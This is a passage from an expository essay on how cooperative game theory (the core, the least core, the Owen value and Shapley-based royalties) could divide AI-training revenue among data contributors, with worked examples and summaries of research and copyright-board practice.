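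Filtering out unusual data instead can help false sellers. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) found that, in a simulated market for model updates, a dense cluster of false sellers could shift the average towards itself. The filter then rejected honest sellers with new information as outliers, and the false sellers received most of the revenue even when they only partly knew what the filter accepted.

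*Quotient Semivalues* repeats an old argument from computer security that an open system needs a trusted authority or some scarce resource to stop people from creating multiple identities. The obvious use of such an authority would be to check that every account belongs to a different person. The fund could then treat all of A's accounts as one player, and A and B would get 1/2 each again. But A could still give the file to a friend, a real person whom the fund could not distinguish from the honest seller C. The fund therefore also has to check the works themselves, using dated records of who published what.

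If checking one person cost $5, checking 100 million would cost $500 million, or 5 per cent of the pool. Publishers and writers' associations already know many of their members, so they could check them more cheaply. But if the fund paid these groups per member, they would have a reason to invent members.

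## The core: divisions that no group would reject

A data fund can also lose genuine contributors. If a writers' association could earn more for its members elsewhere, it has a reason to leave, however fair the payment rule is. The core is the set of divisions that give no coalition a reason to leave. In these divisions, the payments add up to the worth of the whole group, and every coalition receives at least what it could produce alone. *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) traces the idea to Edgeworth's 1881 writings on markets.

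Ana, Ben and Carla have no such division, so their core is empty. They could make $60, $60 and $30 on their own, so keeping all three would take $150, but their joint model is worth only $100.

When the core is empty, the next best divisions are those in the least core, which make the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible. A coalition's shortfall is its worth minus what its members receive, and the smallest achievable value of the largest shortfall is called the least-core value. For the translators, this value is $25. Ana could make $60 alone, and Ben and Carla could make $90 together, but the three have only $100 to divide. The two shortfalls therefore add up to $50, so at least one must be $25 or more. The only division that keeps every shortfall to $25 or less pays Ana and Ben $35 each and Carla $30.

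These are also the Shapley payments, but the stable division and the fair one often differ. *Market games and clubs* (Wooders, 2008) uses the example of a market for gloves. Suppose one person owns a left glove, two people own a right glove each, and a pair sells for $1. In the core, the owner of the left glove gets the whole dollar. If one of the others received 10 cents, the left-glove owner could offer the third person 5 cents instead, and both would gain. The Shapley value gives about 67 cents to the left-glove owner and about 17 cents to each of the others. That seems fairer, since a left glove is as useless alone as a right one. But it isn't stable, because the left-glove owner and one of the others receive about 83 cents between them and could make a dollar on their own.

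### A ceiling on stable payments

In the core, nobody can receive more than their leave-one-out value. The group without Ana must receive at least its own worth, so Ana can receive at most the worth of the whole group minus the worth of the group without her.

This gives a quick test for an empty core. If the leave-one-out values add up to less than the total, no division can be both stable and complete. The translators' values add up to $50 out of $100, and those in the pool game add up to $1 billion out of $10 billion, so both cores are empty. The core is also empty for any curve with diminishing returns, because marginal payments then add up to less than the total, as Flux pointed out to Wicksteed. With constant returns, the core of the pool game contains only one division, which gives each contributor $100. If value grew with the square of the data, the core would contain many divisions,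 including equal shares.

### Seven billion dollars of instability

The calculation of the pool game's least-core value starts with equal payments to all contributors. A coalition containing a fraction t of the contributors then receives a fraction t of the money, but could produce a fraction t^0.1 of the value.

| Share of contributors in the coalition | Could produce | Receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
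| 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 63.1% | 1.0% | 62.1% |
| 7.7% | 77.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% |

The shortfall is largest where the slope of the curve is 1, which is at 7.7 per cent of the contributors. These 7.7 million people could produce $1,000 each but receive only $100 each under equal shares. Any unequal division would give the worst-paid 7.7 per cent less than 7.7 per cent of the money, which would make their shortfall larger. The least core therefore contains only equal shares, and the least-core value is about $7 billion.

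So for identical contributors, the least core gives the same $100 as the Shapley value, but it also measures how strongly some groups would want to leave.

### Coalitions that sell rival models

The $7 billion figure depends on the doubtful assumption that a coalition's model would be worth the same however many rival models existed. Under that assumption, thirteen separate coalitions of 7.7 million people could each train a model worth $7.7 billion. The contributors should then split up and earn about $100 billion from data that supports a single model worth $10 billion. They couldn't earn that much, because the thirteen models would compete for the same customers.

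Wooders restricts the theory to games where a group's worth doesn't depend on the other players around it. This is a reasonable assumption for a pair of gloves in a large market, but not for a general-purpose AI model. Suppose that customers need only one model, and that the contributors who stay in the fund keep selling their model. In the harshest form of competition, the better model earns only the difference in value between the two, and the worse model earns nothing. The coalition of 7.7 million would face a model trained on the other 92.3 per cent of the data, and would earn nothing. A coalition with 90 per cent of the data would earn 99 − 79 = 20 per cent of the original value, less than the 90 per cent it receives under equal shares. No coalition could gain by leaving, so equal shares are now in the core.

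Real competition is milder than this, because rival models differ and some customers use several. The least-core value in the running example could be anything from zero to $7 billion, depending on how much competition lowers prices. A fund would learn more about whether its members might leave by studying that competition than by getting a more precise scaling law.

Most coalitions of contributors couldn't train a model without a developer, because they have the data but not the computing power or the engineers.

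### The developer game

With the developer as a player, the leave-one-out values add up to $11 billion, more than the total, and the core is no longer empty. But it heavily favors the developer. If all contributors receive the same amount, each gets between $0 and $10, and the developer keeps between $9 billion and $10 billion.

A payment of zero is stable because contributors can produce nothing without the developer, so no group of them could do better on its own. A payment above $10 is unstable because the developer and the other 99,999,999 contributors would do better to leave one person out. Every payment in between is also stable. Under diminishing returns, losing any group would cost the developer at least $10 per member, so a developer who pays $10 or less has nothing to gain by dropping anyone.

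| Contributors who leave | Loss in the model's value | Loss per person who leaves | Most that each can get in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 | $10 |
| 50 million | $670 million | $13 | $10 |
| 90 million | $2.1 billion | $23 | $10 |
| 100 million | $10 billion | $100 | $10 |

Large groups are worth more per person than small ones, but divisions in the core don't reward them for it. The developer would lose $10 by dropping any one contributor, and its credible threat to do so limits everyone's payment. Contributors can't raise their payments by threatening to leave together, because they would then have nothing to share.

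Game theorists call this a big boss game. *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players* (2025) describes such games as having a single veto player, the big boss, and many weak players. In one standard example, the big boss is a seller who owns information that many people want to access. *Collecting Information To Improve Decision-Making* (Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer, 2000) studies an arrangement that resembles AI training, in which a single decision-maker collects information from several better-informed people.

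The division becomes more lopsided as the group grows. *Monotonic allocation schemes in clan games* studies games with one or more veto players and diminishing contributions from everyone else. Any core division of such a game can be extended to smaller coalitions so that, as a coalition grows, the veto players receive more and each of the others receives less. In the running example, the most a contributor can get in the core is $79 when there are 10 million contributors and $10 when there are 100 million.

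The core doesn't require equal pay for equal data. Paying half of the contributors $10 and the rest nothing is also stable. *Cores of many-player games; nonemptiness and equal treatment* (Wooders, 2009) gives a similar example with one indispensable player and many identical ones, whose payments in the core can range from almost nothing to a full unit. An unpaid contributor can't offer to replace a paid one, as an underpaid worker usually can, because the developer already uses everybody's data.

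With a second developer, the core is empty again. Suppose two equally capable developers could each train the model, and the second model would add nothing to the value of the first. The group could do without either developer, so in the core neither could earn anything, and the contributors would have to receive the full $10 billion, or $100 each. But then one developer and all but one of the contributors would gain by leaving out the last person, who is paid $100 but adds only $10. The theory therefore makes no prediction about who gets the money.

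### The case for the least core in data valuation

Yan and Procaccia proposed the least core as an alternative to the Shapley value for machine learning. Since the least core can contain many divisions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared payments. This version satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but not additivity.

They see little loss in that, because one can score the model on the whole test from the start instead of adding up values for separate questions. They consider stability much more important if the values are meant as payments, since suppliers paid less than their data's market value may refuse to supply it. They also cite a 1988 study in which the core predicted how people divide money better than the Shapley value did.

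The argument about additivity works for test scores but is weaker for money. In the rare-language example, suppose revenue from the rare language follows t^0.3 and all other revenue follows t^0.1. If the fund applies the least core to the combined revenue, it pays each rare-language contributor about $1,690 and everyone else $84. If it keeps separate accounts for the two products, it pays each rare-language contributor $1,000 and everyone else $91. Choosing one overall game from the start doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to decide which products belong in it.

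The stability argument requires a non-empty core. Yan and Procaccia note that machine learning usually has diminishing returns, which can leave the core empty. The least core then only makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, and in the pool game a coalition could still be $7 billion short.

### What the experiments compared

Yan and Procaccia used the same removal test as Ghorbani and Zou, removing the highest-valued 5 per cent of the training examples at a time. They allowed between 5,000 and 50,000 trained models for each method. On 200 synthetic examples, removing the least core's top-ranked examples damaged the model significantly more than removing the Shapley estimates' top-ranked ones. On 600 photographs of dogs and fish, the least core did only slightly better.

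This is evidence about estimates made with little computation, not about the two concepts themselves. On the synthetic data, the better of the two Shapley methods needed about 2.2 million trained models for its estimates to stabilize, more than forty times the largest budget.

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and reproduced only some of the results. The least core was again better than the Shapley estimates at finding the most valuable examples, although its advantage on the photographs was half a percentage point of accuracy, which was inconclusive. The Shapley estimates were about 50 per cent better at finding mislabelled emails. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado also doubt that either kind of value is suitable for payments, because most values were close to zero and randomness in training can reorder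 many of the examples from one run to the next.

In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) ran the removal test with a faster way of estimating the least core. The least core picked out more important examples than the Shapley value did in a dataset of Boston house prices and in another on diabetes. The Shapley value did better on the third dataset, where the task was to rate 20 language models from 1,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. In further tests, the least core's lead sometimes disappeared after 40 to 50 per cent of the data had been removed. Gemp and colleagues leave open when each method is preferable.

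None of these tests measured stability, the supposed advantage of using the least core to set payments. Removing the top-ranked examples shows whether a ranking is useful, but not whether data owners would take their data elsewhere. Testing that would require actual data owners with outside offers.

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) come closer to showing how the Shapley value and the least core differ, although their players are image regions rather than contributors. They trained a classifier on photographs of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog and on 30 per cent of the cats. The marker raised the model's score for "cat" when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. The Shapley value averages over both situations, and on most of the 100 cat photographs tested it gave the marker more credit than the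 least core did.

Their proof extends the ceiling on core payments to the least core, where a player receives at most its leave-one-out value plus the least-core value. When the least-core value is small, this ceiling prevents a large payment to someone who helps small models but harms the finished one, which the Shapley value can allow. In the pool game, with a least-core value of $7 billion, the ceiling is $7 billion plus $10, which is too high to protect the fund.

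### Sampling a few coalitions out of too many

Computing the least core exactly means solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, with one condition for every coalition. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, did this for 15 training examples, which form 32,768 coalitions. They also trained a small neural network to predict the scores of coalitions they had not tested. Using these predictions considerably reduced the errors in both least-core and Shapley estimates, with as few as 500 real scores.

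Yan and Procaccia instead draw a random sample of coalitions and impose only the conditions for those. They prove that the result probably satisfies most of the other conditions too. If small violations are acceptable, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of contributors, which is about 18 for 100 million. This looks far more practical than the 10^23 models that one guarantee for the Shapley value would require.

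Satisfying most conditions guarantees little in a game this large. If all coalitions are equally likely, as under the Banzhaf value, nearly every draw contains about half of the contributors, who could produce 93 per cent of the value. The least core allows a shortfall of 70 per cent, so the coalition has to receive only 24 per cent of the money. A fund could therefore pass the test by giving the entire $10 billion to 1,000 people, because a random half of the contributors would include about 500 of them and receive about half of the money. The 99,999,000 people who got nothing could produce almost the whole value alone, but a random draw would almost never select that coalition.

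Yan and Procaccia allow the sampler to favour other coalition sizes, but drawing smaller coalitions wouldn't help much, because a random 7.7 per cent of the contributors would still receive about 7.7 per cent of the money. The coalitions most likely to leave are those whose members are all badly paid, and a fund would have to search for them deliberately.

### Stability in large games

Some games become more stable as they grow. Wooders gives the example of identical people, any two of whom can earn $1 by working together. With three people the core is empty, because whoever is left out can offer to replace someone in the pair. With 1,001 people, only one person is left out. Everybody can receive almost 50 cents, and no group could then gain more than some small sum ε per member by breaking away. Divisions that meet this condition form an approximate core.

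This works because people need only one partner to earn almost everything they could earn in a large group. Wooders calls the general condition small group effectiveness. It requires that people can split into groups of limited size with almost no loss per person, and that a large group can always do at least as well as its parts could separately. Every large enough game that meets this condition has a non-empty approximate core, in which most people of the same type receive nearly the same amount if that type is common enough.

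Fairness and stability also come closer together in such games. Wooders and Zame (1987), in *Large Games*, prove that the Shapley value lies in the approximate core if every player has enough near-substitutes. They assume that a combined group can do at least as well as its parts, that similar players make similar contributions, and that no player ever adds more than some fixed amount. (Part of the proof is that a small group gains almost nothing by acting as a single player.)

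A division can be in the approximate core and still be far from the core. Suppose a million people each own a left glove, a million and one each own a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. In the core, every left-glove owner gets a dollar and the right-glove owners get nothing. The Shapley value divides the money almost equally between the two sides. That division is in the approximate core because groups that broke away would gain very little per member, but its payments are far from those in the core.

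An indispensable developer doesn't meet Wooders and Zame's conditions, because it has no substitute and adds the model's entire value, which keeps growing with the amount of data. In the running example, the Shapley value is still in the core, since it gives each contributor about $9, just under the ceiling of $10. But that depends on the shape of the curve. If the last tenth of the data added nothing, the ceiling would be zero, and the Shapley value would be outside the core because it would still pay the contributors something.

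Small group effectiveness is harder to check because it concerns a series of growing games. In Wooders's example with one indispensable player, total worth grows in proportion to the number of people, but small groups without that player produce nothing, so the condition fails. If worth grows only as the 0.1 power of the number of contributors, the condition eventually holds, but only because the value per person shrinks towards zero, until any division is within ε of what people could get elsewhere.

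The pool game fails for a different reason. Two halves of the contributors could each produce 93 per cent of the value, so they produce less together than separately, at least if worth is read literally. Under equal shares, the coalition of 7.7 million is short by $900 per member, nine times the $100 payment.

The results on large games apply to a market with many developers and many contributors, where each developer needs a limited amount of data and could easily be replaced by another. Thousands of hospitals and software firms building small diagnostic models might come close to this, but a few companies that each train on almost all available data do not.

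## Valuing groups instead of individuals

Retraining can measure what ten million people added to a model, but not what one novelist added. A fund could therefore first value a few large groups, such as publishers, programmers and forum users, and then divide each group's money among its members.

Valuing groups also leaves far fewer coalitions to test. Ten groups form only 1,024 coalitions, but at $100 million per training run, training a full-size model for each would cost $102 billion, ten times what the finished model is worth. Five groups form 32 coalitions, which would still cost $3.2 billion, so the fund would probably train smaller models and assume that the results carry over.

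### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley value to players who belong to groups, which game theorists call unions. His rule keeps only the orders of arrival in which the members of each union come one after another. The unions arrive in random order, and so do the members within each union. Player i's Owen value is the average, over these orders, of

v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)

where Q contains everyone in the unions that came before i's, and T contains the members of i's own union who came before i.

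Suppose a fourth translator, Dora, covers the same pair of languages as Ana and Ben. One collection in that pair is worth $60, two are worth $70 and three are worth $78. Carla still adds $30 whoever else is present, so all four collections are worth $108. Without unions, Ana, Ben and Dora each have a Shapley value of $26, the average of the $60, $10 and $8 that the first, second and third collections add.

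Now Ana and Ben form a union. Carla's arrival changes nothing for the other three, so four orders matter.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Dora adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Dora | $60 | $10 | $8 |
| Ben, Ana, Dora | $10 | $60 | $8 |
| Dora, Ana, Ben | $10 | $8 | $60 |
| Dora, Ben, Ana | $8 | $10 | $60 |
| Average (Owen value) | $22 | $22 | $34 |

The union receives $44 in total. This is also its Shapley value in the game between unions, where Ana and Ben count as a single player. That player adds $70 if it arrives before Dora and $18 if it arrives after her, which averages $44. A union's total always equals its Shapley value in this game because its members arrive consecutively, so their contributions in any order add up to what the whole union adds at that point, and the unions arrive in every order equally often.

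The Owen value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but it weakens symmetry. Dora's data is interchangeable with Ana's, yet Dora gets $12 more, because she now arrives first in half of the orders instead of a third. Symmetry holds only among the members of one union and between whole unions. (Forming the union cost Ana and Ben $8 between them, though this can change when the developer is also a player.)

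### Exact values for simple models

*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) shows that some simple models don't require going through the coalitions one by one. One kind sorts cases into bins, for example by age and region, and predicts the most common label among the training examples in the same bin. The prediction depends only on how many examples have each label, not on who supplied them. A bin with 500 examples of each of two labels has 2^1000 coalitions but only about 250,000 possible pairs of counts.

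Bax's method computes Owen values by going through the unions one at a time and updating the probability that the unions arriving before a given one bring a certain number of correct and incorrect labels. It then does a similar calculation within the given union. The running time is polynomial, so it grows as a fixed power of the number of examples instead of doubling with each new one.

Bax extends the method to nearest-neighbour models, which predict by a vote among the k training examples most similar to the new case. Adding a training example can affect the prediction only by bringing the number of voters up to k, or by displacing a more distant voter with a different label when the other votes are evenly split.

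Bax illustrates the bin method with a decision that earns $100 if the prediction is right, loses $500 if it is wrong and earns nothing if the vote is tied. Suppose three people each supply one example, two with the right label and one with the wrong label. Their Shapley values are $150, $150 and −$200. If the two people with right labels form a union, they get $175 each. If one of them instead joins the person with the wrong label, that union gets nothing and the other person with a right label gets $100. So a person with a right label can receive $150, $175 or $100 for the same example, and because these values are exact, none of the variation comes from noise.

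The shortcut doesn't work for language models, because their answers depend on what the texts contain and not just on counts. Bax also warns that payments based on value may increase inequality, because data is probably worth more when it represents people who spend more.

### Simulated dividends

In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* (2023), Vincent and Hecht examined how much such payments depend on how a designer defines value. They generated artificial data with two categories and five features, with each data point representing one person's contribution. They fitted a simple classifier and computed Beta Shapley values in batches of 200 people. Small batches reduce the computation needed, but the resulting values measure what a person adds to a model trained on data from at most 199 others.

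The highest value for any person was 7.34 percentage points of accuracy when the weighting favoured small coalitions and 0.7 points when it favoured large ones. Using 16 categories instead of two lowered the highest value under the small-coalition weighting to 2.90 points. The size of the test set made little difference.

Values under the large-coalition weighting were closer together but produced more unequal payments, because payments depend on relative differences and many of these values were close to zero or negative. The method a fund uses to turn negative values into payments also has large effects. One method raises everybody's value by the same amount until the lowest is zero, so one person's bad data can change the ratio between two other people's payments. Someone with a value of 0.2 gets 1.5 times as much as someone with 0.1 if the lowest value in the batch is −0.1, but 1.33 times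 as much if it is −0.2.

Vincent and Hecht then grouped contributors into coalitions, so that a model could use either all of a coalition's data or none. Two coalitions require only four training runs. When coalitions were fewer and larger, their leave-one-out values were larger and fewer of them were negative. Payments also stayed fairly equal and depended less on how the designer treated negative values, although under the large-coalition weighting this held only when there were few coalitions.

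Vincent and Hecht conclude that individual dividends may be counterproductive, because they depend on discretionary choices and can be very unequal. They would start with a coarser scheme, such as an equally shared 1 per cent tax on the revenue of data-dependent firms, or payments to coalitions. Their case against individual valuation is convincing, but the equality between coalitions is partly an artefact of the design, in which all the coalitions were the same size and all the data came from one artificial source. Real groups, such as speakers of a rare language, differ in size and in the data they supply.

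### Copyright owners as players

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, apply the Shapley value to a few large copyright owners, one output at a time. Their Shapley Royalty Share starts with something the model has generated, such as a painting. A coalition of owners is worth

log (p_S / p_0)

where p_S is the probability that a model trained with the coalition's data would generate the same painting, and p_0 is the probability for a model trained without any of the owners' data. The method computes each owner's Shapley value, replaces negative values with zero and divides by the total. If a customer pays $1 for the painting and the developer passes all of it on, an owner with a share of 0.4 gets 40 cents.

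The experiments treated four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt) or four brands (Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google) as owners, so each experiment needed at most 16 versions of the model. The base model for the paintings was trained on works by the other artists in a collection of about 80,000 works. On average over 20 images, the owner whose work the image resembled received the largest share. A similar test used a language model with 410 million parameters and treated five text collections as owners. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

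These results show that the method can recognise a relevant source, but they are weaker evidence that it sets the right payment. When Wang and colleagues asked for a Coca-Cola logo, which none of the four brands had supplied, the shares were nearly equal, which they regard as the desired result. But Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google would then each receive about a quarter of the royalty for a logo they had little to do with. Because the method converts values to percentages, two equally useful owners split the whole royalty equally whether their data made the output a hundred times more likely or 1 per cent more likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency loses its meaning when only ratios matter.

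An owner's share also depends on how the data is bundled. In one test, an owner who held the parliamentary proceedings, legal texts and a medical collection received a much higher value for the medical abstract than an owner who held only the proceedings. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with "a handful of owners", since small sources would receive tiny and noisy shares. They leave open how to stop owners from merging or splitting their data to increase their royalties.

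*Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025) recommends a similar division of labour. Farchy and Blain wrote the report for the CSPLA, a council that advises France's culture ministry on copyright. They consider Shapley calculations unworkable for general-purpose models, where one catalogue rarely matters much and the calculation may cost more than the payment. They think the method could work for specialised models trained on a few known catalogues, especially for dividing an agreed sum among rightholders.

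Their example has an owner of landscapes, an owner of portraits and an owner of abstract art.

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| Landscapes | 50 |
| Portraits | 40 |
| Abstract art | 30 |
| Landscapes and portraits | 80 |
| Landscapes and abstract art | 80 |
| Portraits and abstract art | 60 |
| All three | 100 |

Farchy and Blain divide $100 of revenue into $42.50, $32.50 and $25, but the Shapley values that follow from their table are $45, $30 and $25. They put what landscapes add to portraits at 30 instead of 40, and what portraits add to the other two at 30 instead of 20. These errors cancel in the total, so checking that the payments add up to $100 would not reveal them.

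### The Copyright Royalty Board

The US Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, already uses Shapley analysis to set prices for certain compulsory licences, which let companies use copyrighted works for a fee without the owners' permission. *Shapley Analysis* (Lichtman, 2024), an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, recounts how the method spread at the Board and argues that the Board should abandon it.

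By 2015 the Copyright Royalty Board had distributed about $127 million in cable-television royalties, and two claimants remained for the last $1 million. The Board's judges called the Shapley value "the optimal measure" of relative value, although neither claimant had proposed it or supplied the evidence needed to use it. Economists then began to submit Shapley models in cases about music streaming, and the Board relied on such models in rate decisions published in 2019 and 2023. According to the Board's *Final Determination After Remand* (2023), an appeals court had sent back part of the 2019 decision, in part because the Board's judges gave too little notice of a new rate structure. But Lichtman reports that a unanimous panel found the use of Shapley analysis "well within the Board's discretion".

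The experts disagreed about who the players were. Some treated all copyright holders as one player, while others separated record labels from music publishers or made finer divisions. Joshua Gans, a witness for the music publishers' association (Gans 2019), submitted the first serious model. Spotify's expert, Leslie Marx, combined all the streaming services into one player to increase their power and offset that of the copyright holders. In *Written Rebuttal Testimony*, Marx also argued that Gans had applied the Shapley model incorrectly.

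Lichtman uses an apartment renovation to show how much such choices matter. The renovation creates $120 of value and requires a decorator, a furniture maker, an estate agent and some painting. With one painter, each of the four gets $30. With three painters, all of them necessary, each of the six people gets $20, so the painters get $60 in total. If any one of the three painters could do the whole job, Lichtman gives each painter $10 and each of the others $30, which is the Owen value with the painters as one union. The ordinary Shapley value gives each painter $2 and each of the others $38.

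| | Painters as separate players | Painters as one union |
|---|---|---|
| All three painters necessary | $60 in total | $30 in total |
| Any one painter is enough | $6 in total | $30 in total |

Grouping the painters halves their income in one case and multiplies it by five in the other. Lichtman's example therefore depends on a grouping he doesn't state, and this dependence supports his point better than his printed numbers do.

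Lichtman's other main objection is that Shapley values don't describe a market. In Gans's glove example, the two owners of right gloves earn 17 cents each, but Lichtman replies that in a real market one would sell and the other would earn nothing. Gans's explanation was that copyright holders would not demand as much as they could from streaming services, because they benefit from competition among the services. Lichtman calls this a just-so story. He adds that the analysis leaves out long-run incentives, and that the Board often controls only some of the payments. It can give music publishers their Shapley value, but record labels remain free to charge the streaming services more than the labels' own Shapley value.

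These objections are strong when a Shapley value is supposed to predict a price. They matter less when a fund wants to divide a fixed sum fairly, as with the last $1 million. The Shapley value's sensitivity to the list of players affects both uses.

The value of a coalition is also disputed, because the Board cannot observe a music industry with one of its parts missing. According to court papers in the *Appendix to USSC Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), the judges considered whether a cash-flow projection for the streaming company Pandora was good enough to support Robert Willig's Shapley model, and accepted the projection over another economist's objections. A data fund, by contrast, could train models without some of the data, but it would still have to convert their performance into money.

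*Identifying an "Effectively Competitive" Market* (Strickler, 2025) gives a more charitable account of why experts disagree. Strickler is the Board's economics judge. The article concerns a webcasting case and different economic models, so it does not answer Lichtman's objections to Shapley analysis. According to Strickler, the judges in that case found several conflicting analyses persuasive because each described only part of the market. Experts could therefore make different assumptions in good faith, but the article gives a fund no way to choose between two lists of players that were both drawn up honestly.

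### How the partition changes the payments

In the running example, every contributor supplies equally useful data, so any difference in pay between groups comes from the grouping alone. Suppose half of the 100 million contributors belong to union A. The table shows the Owen values for different ways of organising the other half.

| Organisation of the other half | Total for union A | Each member of A | Each person in the other half |
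|---|---|---|---|
| One union | $5.00 billion | $100 | $100 |
| Two equal unions | $3.67 billion | $73 | $127 |
| Ten equal unions | $1.84 billion | $37 | $163 |
| 50 million individuals | $1.22 billion | $24 | $176 |

Union A loses up to three quarters of its money even though nobody's data has changed. Smaller units gain because they arrive earlier, just as shell accounts do.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* gives a condition under which splitting pays. If U(s) is the average worth of s similar data points, a group that splits in two can expect a larger total when

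U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0

The condition is that marginal contributions must fall by smaller amounts as data accumulates. For the three overlapping translators, they fall by $50, from $60 to $10, and then by only $2, to $8. The running example's curve also meets the condition.

Data owners can gain by merging when the condition fails. Suppose a $90 model needs any two of three archives. Separately, each archive gets $30. If two merge, they can produce the model without the third and receive the full $90. When the total value is a sum of the values of pairs of owners, as in the French report's example, merging two owners changes nobody's payment.

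Complementary data can make splitting profitable too. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* shows that if n players are all indispensable and one of them splits into k indispensable parts, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). This is why the three necessary painters got half the money instead of a quarter. The paper also proves that no rule can both pay every registered player its exact Shapley value and prevent gains from splitting, so somebody has to decide which players count as one.

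### Who draws the lines

Contributors could choose their own unions, as Vincent and Hecht propose, but in the pool game they would have a reason to keep splitting them until none were left. If the fund defined the groups, it could favour a group by dividing it or punish one by merging it with another. If a regulator defined them, it would probably hear the same arguments from paid experts as the Copyright Royalty Board does.

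*Quotient Semivalues* would instead link items that look like copies or close variants and treat each linked group as one player. In tests on artificial data, the ordinary Shapley value paid people who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates 1.74 times what they would have received for honest submissions, while this method paid them 0.96 times that amount. A publisher that divides its archive between two companies creates no copies, so the fund would need other evidence to detect the split, such as ownership records or linked accounts. The method can also wrongly merge honest people whose work is merely similar.

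*Faithful Group Shapley Value* recommends another solution, which is to pay each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values, so that how people are divided into groups matters less. The paper proves that this is the only rule that both satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and leaves a group's payment unchanged when other people regroup. Under this rule, Union A would get $5 billion in every row of the table.

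The paper estimates the group's total directly, without the individual calculations that grouping was meant to avoid. For large coalitions, it takes samples in which the group has its normal share of the data and compares the effect of adding one more item from the group with that of adding one from outside. The number of models needed still grows at least in proportion to the number of items, so 100 million contributors would require at least about 100 million models.

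A fund with a few large groups, each made up of similar people, could probably train far fewer models by using the continuum formula from the two-language example. It would train models on proportional samples of several sizes. Then, for each group, it would add a substantial block of that group's data to each sample, train another model and measure the improvement. With ten sample sizes and ten groups, this takes 110 models, most of them much smaller than the finished one. As before, the payments would depend heavily on the results for very small models.

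Where the lines between groups are drawn also matters less when data in different groups hardly overlaps. Carla gets $30 however the other translators organise. The million people who write in the rare language get $1 billion in total whether everyone else forms one union or ten, because neither kind of text affects the revenue from the other. A fund that must use the Owen value would therefore do better to separate languages or subjects than publishers with similar archives. Rival organisations within one language could still gain by splitting, but only at each other's expense.

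### Dividing the money within a group

Under the two-stage approach, a union's total does not depend on how it pays its members. The Owen value includes a rule for dividing that total among them, but applying it to millions of members would again require measuring differences too small to detect, so a union would probably use a simpler rule.

Suppose a union receives $3,000 for three members: a novelist, a reporter and a poet. The novelist supplied 20 per cent of the words, the reporter 70 per cent and the poet 10 per cent. The model's answers draw on their work in the proportions 10, 60 and 30 per cent, respectively. Only the novelist and the poet have low incomes.

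| Rule | Novelist | Reporter | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| By volume | $600 | $2,100 | $300 |
| By use | $300 | $1,800 | $900 |
| By need, equally among those with low incomes | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |

Paying every group member equally is easy to calculate, but it encourages people to register invented members. Payment by volume removes that incentive, since splitting the same words between two accounts does not increase the total payment, but it rewards padding. The photo agency Shutterstock pays by the number of images, and Farchy and Blain note that this does not account for the images' quality or what they add to a particular output.

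Paying contributors according to how much their work is used, as Spotify does for music, most closely reflects what customers want from the model. This is practical when a model searches for documents, because the developer can record which ones it read. The use of training data leaves no such record, so it has to be estimated. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating royalty shares for a random sample of outputs and applying the average to total revenue. This gives the right totals on average as long as the shares are unrelated to the price of each output. Payment by use would probably give most of the money to popular authors, and someone whose work taught the model grammar might get very little.

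Paying members according to need does not reflect their contributions, so this rule makes sense only if the union also exists to support them. It reduces inequality more than equal payments do. In Vincent and Hecht's calculations for US households, paying everyone $2,000 lowered the share of total income that would have to change hands for perfect equality by 0.7 percentage points. Paying $4,000 only to households below the median income lowered it by 1.4 points.

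Vincent and Hecht see an advantage in leaving this choice to the members instead of the fund's designers. But members who dislike the rule can leave, which changes the partition. Suppose two unions of 50 million people each receive $5 billion, and half of one union leaves over the rule and forms a third. Under the Owen value, everyone from the divided union, whether they left or stayed, now gets $127 instead of $100, and the other union loses $1.33 billion.

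## When bargaining as a union raises the contributors' share

In the pool game, unions tend to lose money. Ana and Ben lost $8 by uniting against Dora, and a union of half the contributors could lose three quarters of its share to non-members. But contributors in the pool game compete for a fixed sum, while people who propose data unions want a larger sum from the developer. To see whether a union can get one, we need the developer game, in which no coalition earns anything without the developer.

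### One developer and an ocean of contributors

*Values of Large Games II*, by John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley, studies votes in which a few major players control a sizeable part of the total and infinitely many minor players hold the rest. A company with two big shareholders and many small ones is a rough example. Milnor and Shapley call the minor players an "ocean", to suggest their "total lack of order or cohesion". *Individual and Collective Wage Bargaining* (Levy and Shapley, 1997) applies the idea to wages. The employer and any unions are large players, the unorganised workers are the ocean, and the Shapley value determines the wage.

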